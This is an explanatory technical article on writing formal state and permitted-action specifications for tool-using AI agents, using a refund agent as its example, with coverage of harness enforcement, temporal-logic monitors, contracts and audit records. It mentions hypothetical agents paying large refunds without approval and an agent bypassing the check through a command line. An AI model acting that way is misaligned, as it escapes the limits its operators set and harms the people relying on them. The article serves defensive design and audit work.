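# Specifying states and permitted actions to make AI agents explainable and auditable

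## What a state and permitted-action specification is

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model acts by calling tools, for instance to look up an order, edit a file or send a payment. A state and permitted-action specification is a written definition of the states an agent can be in and the actions it may take in each, precise enough for a program to check. Designers use these specifications to run agents, block forbidden actions and describe what agents have done. A specification can also help a customer find out why a request failed, or help a reviewer decide months later whether the agent kept to its rules.

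### Agents, tools and the harness

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025) defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", a definition he settled on after crowdsourcing 211 others. A tool here is a function that other software offers to the model. The model cannot run the tool itself, so it writes a request with the tool's name and arguments. Other software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads before making its next request. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses the word *harness* for all the code that runs between one model call and the next.

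*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) reduces this arrangement to three mathematical parts: a set of states, a function that turns the current state into a prompt, and a function that takes the current state and the model's response and returns the next state or halts. The model's response may be random, but the step from response to next state is deterministic. This division makes specification practical because programmers wrote the harness and can put checks in it, even though nobody can list everything a language model might write.

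### The parts of a specification

A *state* is the set of recorded facts about the agent, its task and its surroundings that a permission depends on. An *action* is a tool call with its arguments, so refunds of $40 and $180 are different actions. A *transition* is a change from one state to the next, and a *guard* is a condition that must hold before an action or transition may go ahead. A *trace* is the ordered sequence of an agent's actions and their results.

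A *finite-state machine* has a finite number of states, is in exactly one of them at a time, and has a rule that fixes which state follows each input. *Turnslide* (Fainman, Kadlecová and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example from a simulated car. Three yes-or-no facts (whether the doors are locked, the brake pedal is pressed and the engine is running) make eight possible states. The guard on the tool that starts the engine requires the doors to be locked and the pedal pressed. A simpler model would list only which tool may follow which. Fainman and colleagues argue against it because whether a call is valid generally depends on the starting state and everything that has happened since. For example, if the driver locks the doors, presses the brake and then turns on the radio, they may still start the engine, even though turning on the radio was the last action.

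For an agent, the specification can take the form of a tuple, that is, an ordered list of parts:

*M* = (*S*, *A*, *s*₀, *P*, *δ*)

- *S* is the set of states and *A* the set of actions.
- *s*₀ is the start state.
- *P* is the permission function. For each state *s* it gives a set *P*(*s*) of actions, possibly empty, which are the permitted actions in that state.
- *δ* is the transition function. Given a state, a permitted action and the result that the tool returned, it gives the next state.

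Many textbook versions leave the result out of *δ*. Agents need it because a tool call can fail and a request for approval can be refused.

Published definitions differ most over what belongs in a state. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026), which covers agents that reach their tools through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol, includes the open connections, the information available to each agent and the capabilities each has received. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) includes the full history of events, a store of named facts such as the caller's identity, and counters for running totals. Neither choice is wrong, because a state needs to hold whatever the permissions depend on, and that varies with the rules.

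### A refund agent

Suppose a shop runs a customer service agent that can pay refunds. The shop wants the agent to check that the order belongs to the customer. It also wants a manager to approve any refund above $100, with each approval covering only that order and that amount. A specification with five states can express these requirements.

| State | Permitted action | Guard | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
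| New | verify_order | none | Verified if the order belongs to the customer; otherwise New |
| New | close_case | none | Closed |
| Verified | issue_refund | the verified order, and at most $100 | Paid if the payment succeeds; otherwise Verified |
| Verified | request_approval | the verified order, and more than $100 | Approved if a manager agrees; otherwise Verified |
| Verified | close_case | none | Closed |
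| Approved | issue_refund | the verified order, and either at most $100 or exactly the approved amount | Paid if the payment succeeds; otherwise Approved |
| Approved | close_case | none | Closed |
| Paid | close_case | none | Closed |
| Closed | none | – | – |

Suppose a customer asks for a $180 refund on order 5521. The agent calls verify_order, the shop's database confirms that the customer owns the order, and the harness records the state as Verified. The model then proposes calling issue_refund for $180 on that order. The call is well formed, and the payment service would send the money. But $180 exceeds the limit in the Verified row, so the harness blocks the call and the state remains Verified.

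The model next calls request_approval for the same order and amount. A manager agrees, and the harness stores the approval and moves the case to Approved. When the model repeats its earlier refund call with the same arguments, the guard is satisfied and the payment goes out. The case moves to Paid, and close_case ends the case.

Inspecting the refund call alone could not have distinguished the blocked attempt from the successful one. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) generalises this point to all tool calls, arguing that a well-formed action is not necessarily a permitted one, since permission may depend on the database, earlier actions, what the user has seen or a prior authorisation. In its system, the language model proposes an action and a separate program decides whether to allow it. If the program denies the action, it can return the rule that failed and a hint in plain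 language, which in the shop's case might be "ask a manager to approve $180 for this order".

The five names in the table are only part of the state. The harness also has to store the order number and the approved amount so that the guards have values to compare. *HEXIS* (WorldBuilder013 and Li, 2026) calls a machine with named states and stored variables an extended finite-state machine. Without the variables, the shop would need a separate Approved state for every amount a manager might approve, or 40,000 states for the amounts from $100.01 to $500.00. It would be worse to record only that a manager had said yes, because the approval for $180 would then also cover a refund of $1,800. Sankar and colleagues tie each confirmation to one exact proposal and let the agent use it once.

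The source of the facts also matters. In the refund example, a customer could write that the manager has already agreed, and the model could treat this as true, but only the result of request_approval moves the case to Approved. *Grounding* means working out from raw tool calls and data which terms of a specification are true. Sankar and colleagues ground theirs in a snapshot of the shop's own records, so the model cannot meet a condition just by stating that it is met.

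### Possible, permitted and chosen actions

An action is *possible* if the tools and their environment would carry it out, and *permitted* if the specification allows it in the current state. The *agent policy* determines which action the agent *chooses* next. In the Verified state, a $180 refund is possible, but the specification forbids it. A $40 refund is permitted, but it is impossible when the payment service is down. Closing a new case without reading it is both possible and permitted but doesn't help the customer, so an agent can follow its specification perfectly and still do its job badly.

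Writers often use the same notation for what is possible and what is permitted, which can cause confusion. The car's guard on starting the engine describes what is possible, since it specifies what the simulated car will accept. The $100 limit is a rule about what is permitted. The payment service does not enforce the limit, so it holds only if another program does.

WorldBuilder013 and Li put the gap between the permitted and the chosen into a formula. At step *t* the model picks an action *a*ₜ at random, with probabilities that depend on its instructions, the task and the history so far. If *A*ₜ is the set of permitted actions at that step, the probability of a deviation is

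*ε*ₜ = Pr(*a*ₜ ∉ *A*ₜ)

Writing the rules into the model's instructions influences this probability but does not reduce it to zero. Over *K* steps, the chance of at least one deviation is 1 − (1 − *ε*₁)(1 − *ε*₂)…(1 − *ε*ₖ), where each *ε* is now the chance of a deviation at that step given that none has occurred before it. If that chance is 1 percent at every step, a 50-step run has about a 39 percent chance of containing a deviation. The 1 percent is illustrative, and real rates vary with the model and the task. Designers of long-running agents want a check outside the model because even a small chance of deviation at each step can become a large one over the whole run.

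### Origins

Explicit tables of states come from two older fields, automata theory and AI planning. In automata theory, Kleene (1951), in *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata*, asked which kinds of events a finite automaton can respond to by entering one of certain states. Rabin and Scott, in *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, later treated such automata as approximating physical machines more closely than Turing's unlimited ones do. In AI planning, Nilsson and Fikes (1970), in *STRIPS*, described each of a robot's actions by its name, preconditions and effects, so that a program could work out which actions applied in a given model of the world. Planners had good reason to avoid listing every state. *Explicit State-Space Representation*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the example of a coffee-delivering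 robot that needs 64 states, every one of which would have to change if its battery level were added.

### Three uses of a specification

The shop could use its table as a *workflow* that drives the agent. A program would then move through the states, verifying the order, comparing the amount with $100 and writing to the manager. It would call the model only for work inside a state, such as reading the customer's message. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, which follow predefined code paths, from agents, in which the model directs its own process. HEXIS compiles written instructions for an agent into this kind of workflow. Each state has one operation, and when that operation finishes, the program follows the first outgoing transition whose guard is true. *CLARITY* (2025), a clinical assistant for routing and triage, also uses a finite-state machine.

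A model inside a workflow cannot skip the manager, because it never picks the next step. It can still cause errors, though. In HEXIS, some guards read a label the model wrote, such as a verdict on whether a check passed, and a wrong label sends the machine down a legitimate path for the wrong reason. A workflow also requires its designer to foresee the route. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take.

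For those open-ended problems, the table can serve as a *limit*. The model plans freely, and the harness compares each proposed call with *P*(*s*) before it runs. *Enforcement* means checking a proposed action this way and blocking, changing or escalating it if it is not permitted. The refund agent could ask the customer questions, write a note or try a different amount, in an order no designer planned, provided the table listed those actions too. LeanGuard works this way and denies calls by default. A call needs at least one rule that permits it, must meet every requirement that applies and must fall under no prohibition. If data that a rule needs are missing, the call fails. Xiao and colleagues write their limits in a richer notation for rules about order in time, and they use the same checker before execution and afterwards on recorded traces.

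Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that a limit's guarantee depends on the recorded facts matching the real situation and on every consequential call passing through the check. If the refund agent also had a general command line on the payment server, its table would offer little protection, because the agent could use the command line to bypass the check.

A *description of observed behaviour* is built from recorded runs. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, arrange the sequences of activities from such runs in a tree and merge all the points that share the same last activity. A run in which a coding agent searches, edits, searches again and then executes gives a small state machine with a loop between searching and editing. Across twelve public datasets, the machines had between 7 and 43 states, few enough for a person to read.

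Such a machine has states and transitions but no permission function. Cho and colleagues build theirs from both failed and successful runs, and a transition means only that some agent once took that step. If a few of the shop's agents had paid $180 without asking anyone, that path would normally appear in the machine beside the proper one. Enforcing the machine as a limit would then turn past violations into permissions. Comparing it with the shop's own table is more useful, because the shop can investigate any path that appears in the machine but not in the table.

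### Explanation, documentation and audit

An *explanation* is an account of why an agent did or did not do something. A specification explains decisions at the boundary between model and tools much better than it explains the model's choices. For the blocked refund, the table gives a short explanation that anyone can check: the case was in Verified, where the limit is $100, the amount was $180, and no manager had approved more. The customer can also see from this what would have changed the outcome. The table does not explain why the model proposed the payment before asking for approval, since the reasons for that lie in the model and the text it had read. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* requires operators to establish which input caused an action, which would provide part of that explanation.

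*Documentation* describes what a system can do and what it may do, without reference to any particular run. The refund table is already documentation, provided the harness enforces the same version that the shop hands out. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan et al., 2026) proposes a standard form for another part of the documentation, a compact Auditability Card for agent systems, modelled on the "model cards" that some developers publish with their models.

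An *audit* determines whether the agent complied on a particular occasion and who was responsible. In an example from Nian and colleagues, a company's agent reads customer records and sends an email, and the next day the recipient reports that the email contained information it should not have. They define *accountability* as the goal of determining compliance and assigning responsibility, *auditability* as the property of a system that makes this achievable, and *auditing* as the work of reconstructing what happened from trustworthy evidence.

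An audit depends on an *audit record*, the stored evidence a reviewer uses to reconstruct and judge what the agent did. If the record is incomplete, the reviewer may be unable to reach a verdict. Suppose the shop's record for order 5521 shows that a manager approved a refund and that the agent paid $180, but omits the amount the manager approved. The manager may have approved the full $180 or only $120, so the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent complied, even though the rule is clear and the payment is recorded.

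## Formal languages for stating what an agent may do

The guards in the shop's refund table are in ordinary English. Before a program can check them, somebody has to write them in a language with an exact meaning. Most of the candidate languages are older than language-model agents. Engineers and logicians designed them for aircraft electronics, robots, concurrent programs and legal codes, so they differ in what they make easy to state. For example, some can state only part of the rule that a refund above $100 needs a manager's approval for that order and that amount, while others can state all of it.

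### State machines and statecharts

The extended finite-state machine behind the refund table can express the whole rule. However, Harel (1987) argued in *Statecharts* that a flat state diagram becomes unmanageable for a complex system because the number of states grows exponentially. He proposed letting states contain other states and letting several parts of a diagram run at the same time.

Nesting states reduces the number of arrows a statechart needs. In the refund table, New, Verified, Approved and Paid each have their own row for close_case. In a statechart, a designer can put all four inside a larger state, Open, and draw one arrow from Open to Closed. An arrow from an outer state applies to every state inside it, including any added later. A new Disputed state inside Open would therefore permit close_case, even if nobody had considered whether it should.

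Parallel states shrink the diagram even more. If the shop's fraud team can put a hold on a customer at any moment, a flat machine needs two copies of every state, one with the hold and one without. A statechart instead adds a second component with two states, Clear and Held, and the guard on issue_refund gains the condition "in Clear". In a larger example from Harel, two components with a thousand states each require a million states in a flat diagram but only two thousand in a statechart. Each arrow is labelled event(condition)/action, and the action can itself be an event to which another component responds.

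Harel also allows an arrow to return the system to whichever inner state it was last in. The shop could use this when a case goes to a human colleague and comes back. But a case that left in Approved would return to Approved, perhaps weeks later, with the old approval still in force. Harel provides an action that clears the system's record of its last state. In his example of a digital wristwatch, removing the battery triggers this action.

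The same watch shows why a specification should state when each action is available. Its printed documentation described both the light and the beeper test as results of pressing certain buttons. Harel found by experiment that the light works whenever the watch is running, but the beeper test works only in some modes. A statechart shows this difference because the designer has to attach each feature to a particular region of the diagram.

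Statecharts now have a standard file format, the World Wide Web Consortium's SCXML. *Lifecycle-Aware code generation* (2025) uses SCXML as an intermediate step between written requirements and program code. *SHERPA* (2025) runs language models inside nested state machines whose transitions can call tools. Current notations also let a state specify behaviour to run on entry and exit, as *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) describes for robots. The shop could use this to store the manager's name and the amount on entry to the Approved state.

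A state machine ties permissions to phases of the work, so its checks are only as reliable as the program's knowledge of which phase the agent is in. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) compared two places to enforce the rule that an agent must complete a verification before any call that writes data. When a machine that tracked phases enforced the rule, the rate of unauthorised writes was 4.4 percent, about the same as the 4.3 percent with no machine. When the rule was enforced at the tool call itself, none of 467 writes went through before verification. The agent with the check at the tool call also completed 49 percent of its tasks, against 20 percent for the phase machine, though this gap may partly reflect the phase machine's additional limits on which tools the agent could use in each phase. The paper's explanation is that a check on the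 action does not depend on a guess about the phase, and this reasoning is general even though the experiment used only one model.

### Preconditions and effects

Languages in the STRIPS line attach the rule to the action from the start. Besides its preconditions, a STRIPS action has a list of facts that it makes true and a list of facts that it makes false, and every fact on neither list stays as it was. PDDL, as *Contract2Tool* (2026) recounts, later standardised these notions of actions, states and goals. In this style the refund call looks like this:

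- **Action:** issue_refund(*order*, *amount*)
- **Precondition:** verified(*order*), and either *amount* ≤ 100 or approved(*order*, *amount*)
- **Makes true:** paid(*order*)
- **Makes false:** verified(*order*), approved(*order*, *amount*)

This description no longer uses named states. Each fact refers to an order, so the agent can work on several orders at once without the designer having to add more states. A refund removes verified(*order*), so a second refund on the same order fails its precondition. Original STRIPS has only true-or-false facts, so the comparison with $100 needs a later extension of PDDL that handles numbers.

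Planners traditionally used preconditions to describe what is possible. *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026) uses them this way in its PDDL-MIND system, which checks each event in a story before adding it to the record and rejects any that could not have happened. The shop's $100 limit describes what is permitted. Mixing the two in one list does no harm when a person writes it, but it matters more for Contract2Tool, which studies whether a program can learn preconditions from evidence of how tools behave. Such evidence can show that a refund needs a valid order number, but not that the shop requires a manager's approval, unless the tool already refuses refunds without it.

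Classical planning also assumes that an action has its listed effects. Tools for agents can fail or return nonsense, so some newer systems add a *postcondition*, a test on the result. *ToolGate* (2026) writes each tool as a Hoare triple, {*P*} *t* {*Q*}, which means that if *P* holds before *t* runs, *Q* holds afterwards. If a result fails the postcondition or has the wrong format, ToolGate leaves the recorded state unchanged. This could lead to a duplicate refund if the payment service sends the money but returns a garbled receipt, because the unchanged state would still permit the agent to pay. The shop would therefore want a separate "payment uncertain" state that permits only an enquiry.

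*Soteria* (2026) instead limits preconditions to checks on a call's inputs, such as whether the amount is a positive number. It states rules about earlier events as separate logical formulas over the whole trace, so the need for a manager's approval would be one of these formulas. An execution conforms only if it satisfies both the preconditions and the formulas.

### Invariants in TLA+ and Event-B

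Preconditions govern one action at a time, and a designer can get each of them nearly right and still leave a gap between them. TLA+ and Event-B, two languages for specifying software, let the designer also write an *invariant*, a condition that must hold in every state the system reaches. For the refund agent, let *phase* be the named state, *approved* the amount a manager approved and *paid* the amount paid, both initially zero. The invariant is

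*paid* > 100 ⇒ *paid* = *approved*

An Event-B machine consists of variables, invariants and events. *Managing LTL properties in Event-B refinement* (2014) gives the general form of an event, which has parameters, a guard and a formula relating the old values of the variables to the new ones, marked with a prime. For a single verified order, the refund event is:

**any** *a* **where** (*phase* = Verified ∧ *a* ≤ 100) ∨ (*phase* = Approved ∧ (*a* ≤ 100 ∨ *a* = *approved*)) **then** *phase*′ = Paid ∧ *paid*′ = *a* **end**

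In TLA+, the same content would be one of several alternatives in a formula called *Next*, which covers every step the system can take. *AgentRFC* (2026) applies TLA+ to the protocols that agents use to communicate. It summarises a whole specification as *Init* ∧ □[*Next*], which means that the system starts in a state that satisfies *Init* and every step either satisfies *Next* or changes nothing.

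A program called TLC can then check every reachable state of a small version of the system, such as one where the only amounts are $50, $101 and $180. If a designer had let the Approved state accept any amount, TLC would return a short run that breaks the invariant: verify the order, get approval for $101, refund $180. AgentRFC checks its 11 invariants one at a time, because TLC stops at the first violation, and then replays each failing run against a live implementation to see whether the software has the same fault.

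TLC checks only the amounts in the small version. A proof covers all amounts, usually by showing that the invariant holds at the start and that no event leads from a state that satisfies it to one that doesn't. As often happens, the refund invariant fails the second part. For example, a state in which *phase* is Verified and both *paid* and *approved* are 180 satisfies the invariant. If the agent then obtains approval for $200, *approved* becomes 200 while *paid* is still 180, and the invariant fails. The real system can never be in that first state, since a payment moves the case out of Verified for good, but the invariant alone doesn't rule it out. The designer has to add a second invariant, that *paid* is zero whenever the case is in New or Verified, and the proof then succeeds. Finding such helper invariants is much of the work. *TLAPS-Bench* (2026) describes an AI agent doing it for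 a different rule, that no two nodes in a network use a shared resource at once. The agent used TLC's failing runs to refine its helper invariant and a separate proof checker, TLAPS, to confirm the result.

Event-B also has *refinement*, in which a designer replaces a simple machine with a more detailed one. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) sets out the proofs this requires, including a proof that each guard in the detailed machine is at least as strict as the guard it replaces. The shop's managers could agree on a one-page machine, and programmers could then add databases and retries without ever permitting a refund that the one-page machine forbids. Not every standard proof suits an agent. For example, the refund machine fails the proof that some event is always enabled, by design, because a closed case permits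 nothing.

### Temporal logic and its automata

*Linear temporal logic* describes whole runs, whereas the languages above describe steps. The version used for agents is usually LTL*f*, which covers finite traces, because a session ends. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, build it from simple true-or-false propositions, the connectives "not", "and" and "or", and two temporal operators, X ("next") and U ("until"). The other operators are abbreviations for combinations of these. *DeepDFA* (2026) lists a fuller set that includes the weak form of "next".

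| Operator | Name | True at a position in the trace when |
|---|---|---|
| X *φ* | next | there is a next position and *φ* holds there |
| N *φ* | weak next | *φ* holds at the next position, or there is none |
| *φ* U *ψ* | until | *ψ* holds now or later, and *φ* holds at every position from now until just before that |
| F *φ* | eventually | *φ* holds now or at some later position |
| G *φ* | always | *φ* holds now and at every later position |

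Let *r* mean that the agent issues a refund above $100, and *a* that a manager approves. A first attempt at "no refund before approval" is ¬*r* U *a*. This asks for too much, because "until" requires the approval to happen at some point, and a customer who only wants a tracking number would leave the agent in violation. The correct rule allows for sessions with no large refund:

(¬*r* U *a*) ∨ G ¬*r*

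Xiao and colleagues use this form for a rule that a refund must follow a check.

To turn the formula into an automaton, call it *φ* and work out what it demands of the present step and what it leaves for later. Either the manager approves now, in which case nothing further is required, or the agent makes no large refund now and *φ* must hold for the rest of the trace, if there is any:

*φ* = *a* ∨ (¬*r* ∧ N *φ*)

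Each step of a trace makes *a* and *r* true or false, which gives four cases.

1. If neither is true, the equation reduces to N *φ*, so the demand on the rest of the trace is again *φ*.
2. If only *a* is true, the formula is satisfied whatever happens next.
3. If only *r* is true, both halves fail and no continuation can repair the trace.
4. If both are true in the same step, the first half holds and the formula is satisfied.

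Only three different demands ever arise, and they become the automaton's three states.

| State | Neither | Approval only | Refund only | Both | Is it acceptable to stop here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Waiting | Cleared | Violated | Cleared | yes |
| Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | yes |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated | no |

A session in which the agent verifies the order and then pays $180 goes from Waiting to Violated at the second step. If the manager approves between those steps, the session moves to Cleared and stays there after the payment. The too-strict formula ¬*r* U *a* gives the same automaton, except that a session may not end in Waiting. "Until" forbids a refund only *before* the approval, so a harness that logged an approval and a refund as one event, as in the fourth case, would allow the refund.

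The automaton serves as a monitor. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026) states, for robot planning, that the trace satisfies the formula exactly when the run ends in an accepting state. Three states is small for such an automaton, whose size in the worst case is doubly exponential in the length of the formula, according to *Model Checking Strategies from Synthesis Over Finite Traces* (2023). Designers can make the automaton easier to compute by writing rules about the past, such as "whenever a large refund happens, an approval has happened earlier". The lecture abstract *Linear Time Logic in Finite Trances* reports an exponential improvement in computing the automaton for logics with only past-time operators.

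Formulas can also apply to recorded runs or to models of everything an agent might do. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) turns one recorded run, with its tool names, arguments and results, into a small model and checks the formulas on it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys the broader approach, which starts from a model whose states include task progress, memory and past calls, and searches all its paths for one that violates a formula.

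LTL*f* can mislead people used to the version for endless runs in two ways. First, G F *c* means on an endless run that *c* happens again and again, but De Giacomo and Vardi show that on a finite trace it means only that *c* holds at the last position. A shop that wants a confirmation after each refund has to write G(*refund* → F *c*) instead. Second, the logic can state that if an action happens, its precondition held, but not that the action is available whenever the precondition holds, because its formulas describe the runs that occur and not the runs that could have occurred. An agent that never issues a refund therefore satisfies the refund rule, and the formula doesn't entitle the customer to one.

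### Tying approval to an order, an amount and a time

Once any manager has approved anything, the small automaton accepts every later refund in the session, because the propositions *a* and *r* don't record the order or amount. Adding a separate pair of propositions for each order and amount would be impractical.

*Metric first-order temporal logic* solves this with variables that range over data and with time limits on its operators. In Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, the basic pattern is that for every object, an irreversible action on it requires an earlier approval for it. The refund rule, with a limit of 24 hours on approvals, becomes

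G ∀*o* ∀*m* ((refund(*o*, *m*) ∧ *m* > 100) → ONCE[0,24] approved(*o*, *m*))

For every order *o* and amount *m* above 100, if the agent refunds *m* on *o*, then a manager approved exactly *m* on *o* within the past 24 hours.

Kekatos and colleagues give their monitor, an existing program called MonPoly, the pattern of a violation instead of the rule. For the shop, the pattern would be refund(*o*, *m*) ∧ *m* > 100 ∧ ¬ONCE[0,24] approved(*o*, *m*), and MonPoly would report every event that matches. They ran a rule of the same form that requires consent less than 24 hours old for data exports. Of three identical export calls, MonPoly accepted the one made 12 hours after consent, reported the one made at 48 hours, and accepted the one made 10 hours after fresh consent.

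The formula checks that an approval exists but doesn't use it up, so the agent could still pay the same $180 twice in a day. A second rule catches this by treating refund(*o*, *m*) ∧ ONCE paid(*o*) as a violation, where paid(*o*) records a successful payment. Rules can also count events. Another of the tested rules reports the third operation of a device within six hours, and the shop could limit refunds per customer in the same way.

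The more precise rules can be checked only if the log records the details they refer to. Kekatos and colleagues propose binding each approval to the exact payee and amount, but they could not test this because the recorded agent runs they studied lacked the necessary fields. None of those runs had timestamps either, so they wrote their own logs for the timed rules. The results show that the language can express such rules and that a monitor can evaluate them. To use them, a shop would need a harness that records order numbers, amounts and times.

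### Contracts between an agent and its environment

When a large refund goes out wrongly, the fault may lie with the agent or with something the agent relied on, such as an approval service that returned a reply for the wrong order. An *assume-guarantee contract* puts the two in separate formulas. Xiao and colleagues bring this idea from engineering into their ContrAgent system and define an agent contract as

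*C* = (*V*, *φ*ₐ, *φ*₉)

- *V* is a finite set of checkable propositions. Some depend on the agent's own actions, such as which tool it calls, with what arguments and how many times. Others depend on the environment, such as tool results, user messages and granted permissions.
- *φ*ₐ is the assumption, a temporal formula that may use only the environment's propositions.
- *φ*₉ is the guarantee, a temporal formula that may use all of them.

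A session satisfies the contract when *φ*ₐ → *φ*₉ holds for its trace. For the shop, the assumption could be that the approval service never returns a reply without an order number and an amount. The guarantee could be that every refund above $100 matches the approved order and amount, which the harness stores when the service replies. ContrAgent's Match proposition compares an argument of the call with a stored value. A separate step evaluates Match and any comparison of numbers, so the automaton receives only true or false and stays finite. This is less general than quantifying over all orders, since the designer must choose in advance which values to store, but it is enough when the agent handles one case at a time.

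During a session, each contract has one of three values. It is IDLE if its assumption has been permanently violated, FAIL if its guarantee has been permanently violated but its assumption has not, and ACTIVE otherwise. For example, a contract that requires a confirmation after each refund stays ACTIVE while a confirmation is outstanding and becomes FAIL only if the session ends without one.

Under the implication *φ*ₐ → *φ*₉, a contract counts as satisfied whenever the assumption *φ*ₐ is false, whatever the agent did, so an overly strong assumption can excuse behaviour the designer meant to forbid. ContrAgent reduces this risk while the agent is running by rejecting any event that permanently breaks either formula. It can also withhold a faulty tool result from the agent, although this doesn't undo anything the tool has already done. Keeping the two formulas separate helps a reviewer because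 the report names the contract, the action and which formula failed.

Designers can also check some properties of contracts before any agent runs. A contract is *compatible* if some environment could meet its assumption, and *consistent* if some agent could satisfy it. ContrAgent also tests whether all the contracts in a library can hold together and, if they can't, lists the smallest sets that conflict. This test can miss conflicts that arise only after a particular action. For example, two rules might require different next actions after a refund, so no agent that issues a refund could obey both. But an agent that never issues a refund satisfies both, so the rules pass the test unless the designer also checks whether a refund is still possible.

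### Permission, prohibition and obligation

*Deontic logic* is the logic of permission and obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) describes a traditional scheme in which obligation is the basic notion. An act is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory, and permitted if not doing it isn't obligatory. "It is obligatory that *p*" doesn't imply that *p* is true, because people break rules. In TLA+ and Event-B, by contrast, a step that fails its guard is not a step of the specified system. A shop that wants to state what should happen after a wrongful refund therefore needs a language in which wrongful refunds can occur.

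Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, distinguish *weak* permission, where the rules contain no prohibition, from *strong* permission, where a rule explicitly permits the act. They consider the traditional scheme, which makes "permitted" equivalent to "not forbidden", unsatisfactory. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) illustrates the difference, which standard deontic logic can't express, with a housing rule that expressly allows cats and doesn't mention bobcats.

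This difference determines what happens when an agent makes a call that no rule mentions. Suppose the shop's programmers add a tool called issue_store_credit and nobody updates the specification. The refund table has no row for the tool, so the harness blocks it, as LeanGuard would. ContrAgent rejects only calls that violate a contract, so it would allow store credit of any amount. Requiring strong permission blocks some useful calls because nobody thought to list them, but relying on weak permission can let harmful ones through. For tools that move money or delete data, blocking a useful call is usually the less serious mistake, because the customer can ask again.

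The choice matters more when rules conflict. In an example from Governatori and colleagues, one rule bars vehicles from a park, another requires them to enter in an emergency, and nothing settles which rule is stronger. Their logic then derives neither the ban nor the duty, so both entering and staying out are weakly permitted. Similarly, if one shop rule barred refunds on accounts under a fraud hold and another required refunds within 14 days, a gate that allowed everything not provably forbidden would pay the refund.

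The notation only partly determines the default for actions that no rule covers. A designer can add a closing rule to a set of temporal formulas, for example that every tool call must fall under one of the listed permissions. Checking the formulas still gives only a yes or no, but an auditor may want to know whether a rule permitted the call or no rule covered it. The harness can preserve this information by storing the name of the permitting rule with each call.

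Governatori and colleagues write rules as defaults that stronger rules can override, which suits a limit with exceptions. The refund rule takes two lines and a priority:

- *r*₁: LargeRefund ⇒ obligatory not to pay
- *r*₂: LargeRefund, Approved ⇒ permitted to pay
- *r*₂ is stronger than *r*₁

The second line has to be a permission. If it were an obligation, a manager's approval would require the agent to pay even after the customer had withdrawn the request. The same structure fits statutes. Governatori and colleagues encode an Australian law that generally forbids credit business but permits it for licence holders.

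They also have an operator for duties that arise when another duty fails. In their example, a customer must pay an invoice within seven days, or else pay 5 percent interest, or else 10 percent. If this is written as a single chain, a customer who pays late with 10 percent interest has complied, though less well than one who paid on time, but if it is written as three separate rules, the same customer has broken two. A shop could write "obtain approval first, or else report the refund to a manager the same day" in either form, and an auditor would reach different verdicts on the same record. *Obligation-Producing Actions* (2026) addresses a related problem by letting actions create obligations in the situation calculus, a language for describing actions and the facts they change. For example, paying a refund could create a duty to notify the customer.

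### Comparing the languages

Designers can combine these languages. For example, a shop might keep a statechart for its staff, a temporal formula for the monitor and an invariant for the engineers. The last column of the table is a judgement based on the training each notation requires.

| Language | What it can express | How to check it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended state machines and statecharts | phases of work, stored values, nested and parallel states | run the machine beside the agent and look up each call | most staff, while the diagram stays small |
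| STRIPS and PDDL | conditions and effects of each action, for many objects at once | test the precondition before a call and update the facts afterwards | programmers, and others one action at a time |
| TLA+ and Event-B | guarded steps and invariants over every reachable state | search a bounded model, or prove the invariants for all cases | engineers with training in formal methods |
| Temporal logic on finite traces | the order of events in a session, including things that must happen later | compile the formula to an automaton and feed it the trace | specialists, and others with a plain-language translation |
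| Metric first-order temporal logic | order of events for particular objects and amounts, with time limits | give a monitor a log with data and timestamps | specialists |
| Assume-guarantee contracts | temporal rules divided between the agent and its environment | run one automaton for the assumption and one for the guarantee | specialists for the formulas, operators for the reports |
| Deontic and defeasible logic | explicit permissions, exceptions, and duties that follow a violation | derive what the rules imply from the facts and the priorities | lawyers and compliance staff, one rule at a time |

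## What theory says can be proved and enforced

Some rules are easy to write down but impossible to enforce with a given mechanism. One line of temporal logic can state that every refund is eventually confirmed, but a harness that can only stop the agent can't enforce this rule, because stopping the agent never helps to get a refund confirmed. Results from computer security and control engineering show which rules a harness can enforce. Proofs can then show, before any agent runs, that a particular design follows its rules.

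### What halting can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, considered a monitor that watches a program step by step and can only halt it, just before a step that would break a rule. He showed that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. The monitor has to decide from the steps so far, so any rule it enforces must meet three conditions:

1. The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs.
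2. Once a run has broken the rule, no continuation can repair it. Otherwise the monitor would halt runs that were going to turn out well.
3. Every run that breaks the rule does so at some definite step. Otherwise the monitor would never have a reason to halt it.

The rule against large refunds before approval meets all three because the payment itself breaks it, but the confirmation rule doesn't meet them. Suppose the agent pays a refund, looks up another order and writes a note. The customer has no confirmation yet, but the agent could still send one. If the monitor halts the agent, the customer will never get a confirmation, and if the monitor waits, the confirmation may never come. The monitor could satisfy the rule by forbidding all refunds, but that would also stop agents that pay and confirm properly.

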